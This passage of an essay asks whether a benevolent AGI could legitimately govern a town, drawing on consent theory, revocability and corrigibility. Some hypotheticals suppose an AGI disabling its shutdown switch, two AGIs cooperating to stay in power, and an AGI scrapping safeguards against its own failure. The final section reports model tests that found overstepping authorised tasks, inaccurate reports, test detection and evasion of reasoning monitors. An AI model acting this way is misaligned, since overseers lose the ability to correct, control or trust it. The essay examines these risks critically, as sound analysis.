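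Mill also made an exception that an AGI's supporters could try to apply to all of humanity. He thought that despotism could be legitimate over peoples who were not yet able to improve through free discussion, provided that it aimed at their improvement. Humanity would not meet that description merely because an AGI was more intelligent, since people would still be able to learn from discussion. Mill worked for the East India Company and applied the exception to India, which suggests how readily rulers can decide that it covers their own subjects.

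In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill argued that even a perfectly good, all-seeing despot would make its people passive, because they would have no reason to think hard about matters they couldn't affect. An AGI could hold debates and teach civics, but residents might not prepare much for a debate about a levee if the AGI had already decided what to build.

### Consent that the ruler has produced

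The AGI might argue that people who stay in the town consent to its rule. David Hume rejected a similar argument about states, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He imagined a man whom others had carried onto a ship, and who must obey the captain or jump into a stormy sea. Hume thought nobody could sensibly say that the man consents by staying aboard. The philosopher A. John Simmons thinks that silence or staying put counts as consent only if everyone understands it as consent, it is clear when and how to consent, consenting is not difficult, and the consequences of refusing are not too bad.

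An agreement can still bind people when their alternative was terrible. People who buy health insurance because they fear ruin still owe the premiums. Similarly, if a river was dangerous before the AGI arrived, a family that accepts the AGI's help may be bound by the terms. The case is different if the AGI let the local buses stop and the school close, because it would then have created the hardship that made the family agree.

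Lazar has similar doubts about consent to digital platforms. A person can leave the digital world altogether, but would lose too much for leaving to be a reasonable alternative. People who share their data also allow inferences about others who have refused to share theirs. In the town, a family that let the AGI read its messages would also reveal a good deal about the neighbours.

An AGI that had governed for a generation could shape what people think of it. The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed that people's acceptance of a ruler's justification doesn't count if the ruler's own coercive power produced that acceptance. Krook gives a historical example in *When Autonomy Breaks*. Before the American Civil War, defenders of slavery claimed that slaves were happy, and Northerners often remarked on how happy they looked as they sang in the fields. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from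 slavery, replied that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Krook concludes that people without freedom can't be truly happy. That seems too strong. An AGI might make people really happy, and that would be a benefit, but their happiness wouldn't be independent evidence that the AGI had a right to rule them.

Suppose an outside observer thinks it equally likely that the AGI governs well or badly. If it governs well, there is a 90% chance that a survey will find most people content. If it governs badly and hasn't shaped their opinions, the chance is 30%. A survey that finds them content should raise the observer's confidence that it governs well from 50% to 75%. But if the AGI can make people content however it governs, the chance is 90% in both cases, and the observer should stay at 50%. The survey is then no evidence of how well the AGI governs, even if everyone answers truthfully.

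Every government shapes its citizens' views, at least through its schools, so if any influence invalidated consent, no state could have its citizens' consent. In most democracies, though, parents, churches, employers and opposition newspapers also influence people, and they promote different views from the government's. The objection that an AGI has shaped its subjects' consent grows stronger as the AGI takes over or crowds out those other influences.

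### Evidence that the AGI did not make

Before the AGI takes office, residents could write down what would count as failure. They might agree, for example, that its rule has failed if more than twenty people drown in ten years, or if it moves anyone by force. Later generations may have good reasons to change the list, but they would at least know what the original residents wanted before the AGI could influence their views.

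They would also need figures that the AGI didn't collect. A retired surveyor could measure the river with a painted pole, and doctors in another country could count deaths among people who have moved there. If the country introduced the AGI gradually, it could choose by lottery which towns got it first and compare them with those still waiting, until the last town joined. This would be much better than comparing the present with the past, because flood years and new medicines would affect both groups.

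People outside the AGI's reach are another source of evidence. Foreign inspectors, new arrivals and people who have left can compare its rule with something else. People who have left may be unusually critical and new arrivals unusually keen, so it would be best to hear from both. If residents can easily leave, their staying is also evidence, especially if they have lived elsewhere and come back.

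This evidence mainly concerns whether the AGI serves people well, so it could help satisfy Raz. Estlund could accept every figure and still ask what gives the AGI the right to rule. Free and informed agreement would matter more to him, particularly if people knew they could withdraw it.

### Keeping a way out

Rost describes a fiduciary theory of government, under which people need not have chosen their guardian as long as it acts in their interest and the arrangement remains revocable. Rost considers this theory the most favorable to AI rule, so an AGI's legitimacy may depend on whether people could really end its rule.

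Chin and colleagues offer a way to check whether people could end an AGI's rule. They think that people in control of something can set and reset their goals, notice what is happening, decide what to do, act on the decision, and overcome obstacles. A town would therefore need to be able to want the AGI gone, find out that it was governing badly, agree to remove it, and then run the pumps without it. Losing any one of these abilities could make the others useless.

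The more residents depend on an AGI, the worse it can govern before they have a financial reason to leave. Suppose that after one year, returning to human government would cost each household $2,000. If residents look ten years ahead, the AGI can be up to $200 a year worse for them than human government before leaving is worth the cost. If the cost has risen to $40,000 after thirty years, the AGI can be up to $4,000 a year worse. A benevolent AGI wouldn't exploit this, but residents would have little reason to leave over its honest mistakes.

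**Fixed terms.** The AGI's powers could expire after five years unless people renewed them. Roman dictators normally held office for no more than six months, until Sulla took the post without a time limit and Julius Caesar became dictator for life. Renewal would be a formality once nobody else could do the AGI's work. An AGI that expected people to die after its term ended could also declare an emergency and stay on, or set an end date as remote as the AI Nanny's handover.

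**Referendums.** A referendum lets people end the AGI's rule without proving that it did anything wrong. But if the AGI persuaded one voter in twenty to switch to its side, a 54% vote to remove it would fall to 49%. It might also word the question or count the votes. In 1800, Napoleon's government announced about three million votes for the constitution that had put him in power, roughly double the real number. People could count paper ballots by hand, bar the AGI from campaigning, and require it to win 60% to stay. These safeguards wouldn't help much if people voted to remove the AGI and then found that they couldn't keep hospitals open without it.

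If there are other places to live, a family can escape an AGI's rule by moving away, without having to win a vote. A ruler that loses many families also learns that something is wrong. But the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that departures can weaken protest at home. If 2,000 of a town's residents approve of the AGI and 1,000 don't, approval is 67%. If half the critics leave, it rises to 80%, although nobody has changed their mind. People who depend on the AGI's medicine may be unable to leave, and under a singleton, a single power ruling the whole world, there would be nowhere to go. A ruler that thinks leaving is bad for people may stop them. After more than 2.5 million people had left East Germany, its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961 and called it a protective rampart.

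**Rival systems.** If the town was unhappy with its AGI, it could hire another, and it could have each check the other's work. This would work best if different people had built them from different data, because copies would tend to share faults. But two benevolent AGIs might agree that it would be a disaster for the town to manage without either of them, and cooperate to prevent that. Even if they remained rivals, the residents would only be choosing between guardians, and could get hurt if the two fought.

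**Human skills.** People can safely dismiss the AGI if they can still run the pumps and the hospital. To keep those skills, they would need regular practice without it. Suppose a practice week each year causes two deaths because ambulances are slower. The council thinks there is a 1% chance each year that the country will suddenly have to do without the AGI, and that practice would then save a thousand lives. The expected benefit is ten lives a year, so the council keeps the practice week. The AGI puts the chance at 0.01%, which makes the expected benefit a tenth of a life, so it cancels the practice week to save the two. If the AGI is overconfident, its attempt to save lives would remove the protection against its own failure.

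**A working shutdown.** Rost argues that identifiable human institutions must hold the power to switch the system off and must be able to use it with the abilities they have. The council might keep the keys to the AGI's power supply, with pumps that return to safe fixed settings when the AGI's signal stops. This fails if the AGI has copied itself elsewhere, or if so many services rely on it that switching it off would kill people, in which case the council might never dare to do so. The AGI might also disable the switch if it was sure that a shutdown would hurt people, as the robot in the off-switch game might.

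AI researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates with people who correct it or shut it down, even when its other goals give it a reason to resist. Rost says nobody yet knows whether researchers can build corrigibility into a system capable of resisting. Corrigibility would also require an exception to paternalism. The AGI could overrule people about their diets and houses, but it would have to let them remove it, even if it correctly predicted that two hundred of them would drown as a result.

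These safeguards could also fail together. Rost observes that checks which are separate in an ordinary government all rely on the same ability to oversee the AI. Residents who can't tell that it is governing badly have no reason to vote against it, let its term expire, move away or turn the key.

### Staying within a mandate

A more modest arrangement would give the AGI authority only over flood control. The AGI would then have to stay within that mandate even when it could do more good outside it. Developers already struggle with a much simpler version of this problem.

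On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was hard to keep a model within its limits while letting it push through obstacles.

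The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had seemed to be an improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model never went beyond the authorised target in a test the company had designed, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards. But Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, with the standard safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway because it seemed harmless. A paternalistic AGI authorised only to control floods could justify going further in the same way.

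OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. It also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading systems that monitor its written reasoning.

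These models were doing tasks such as programming rather than governing, so the results are only indirect evidence about an AGI ruler. They do suggest that a model that stays within limits on one test may not do so elsewhere. If a model behaves better when it knows people are testing it, the town could give an AGI a perfect score on flood control and find out only later that it had also been choosing who could live by the river.
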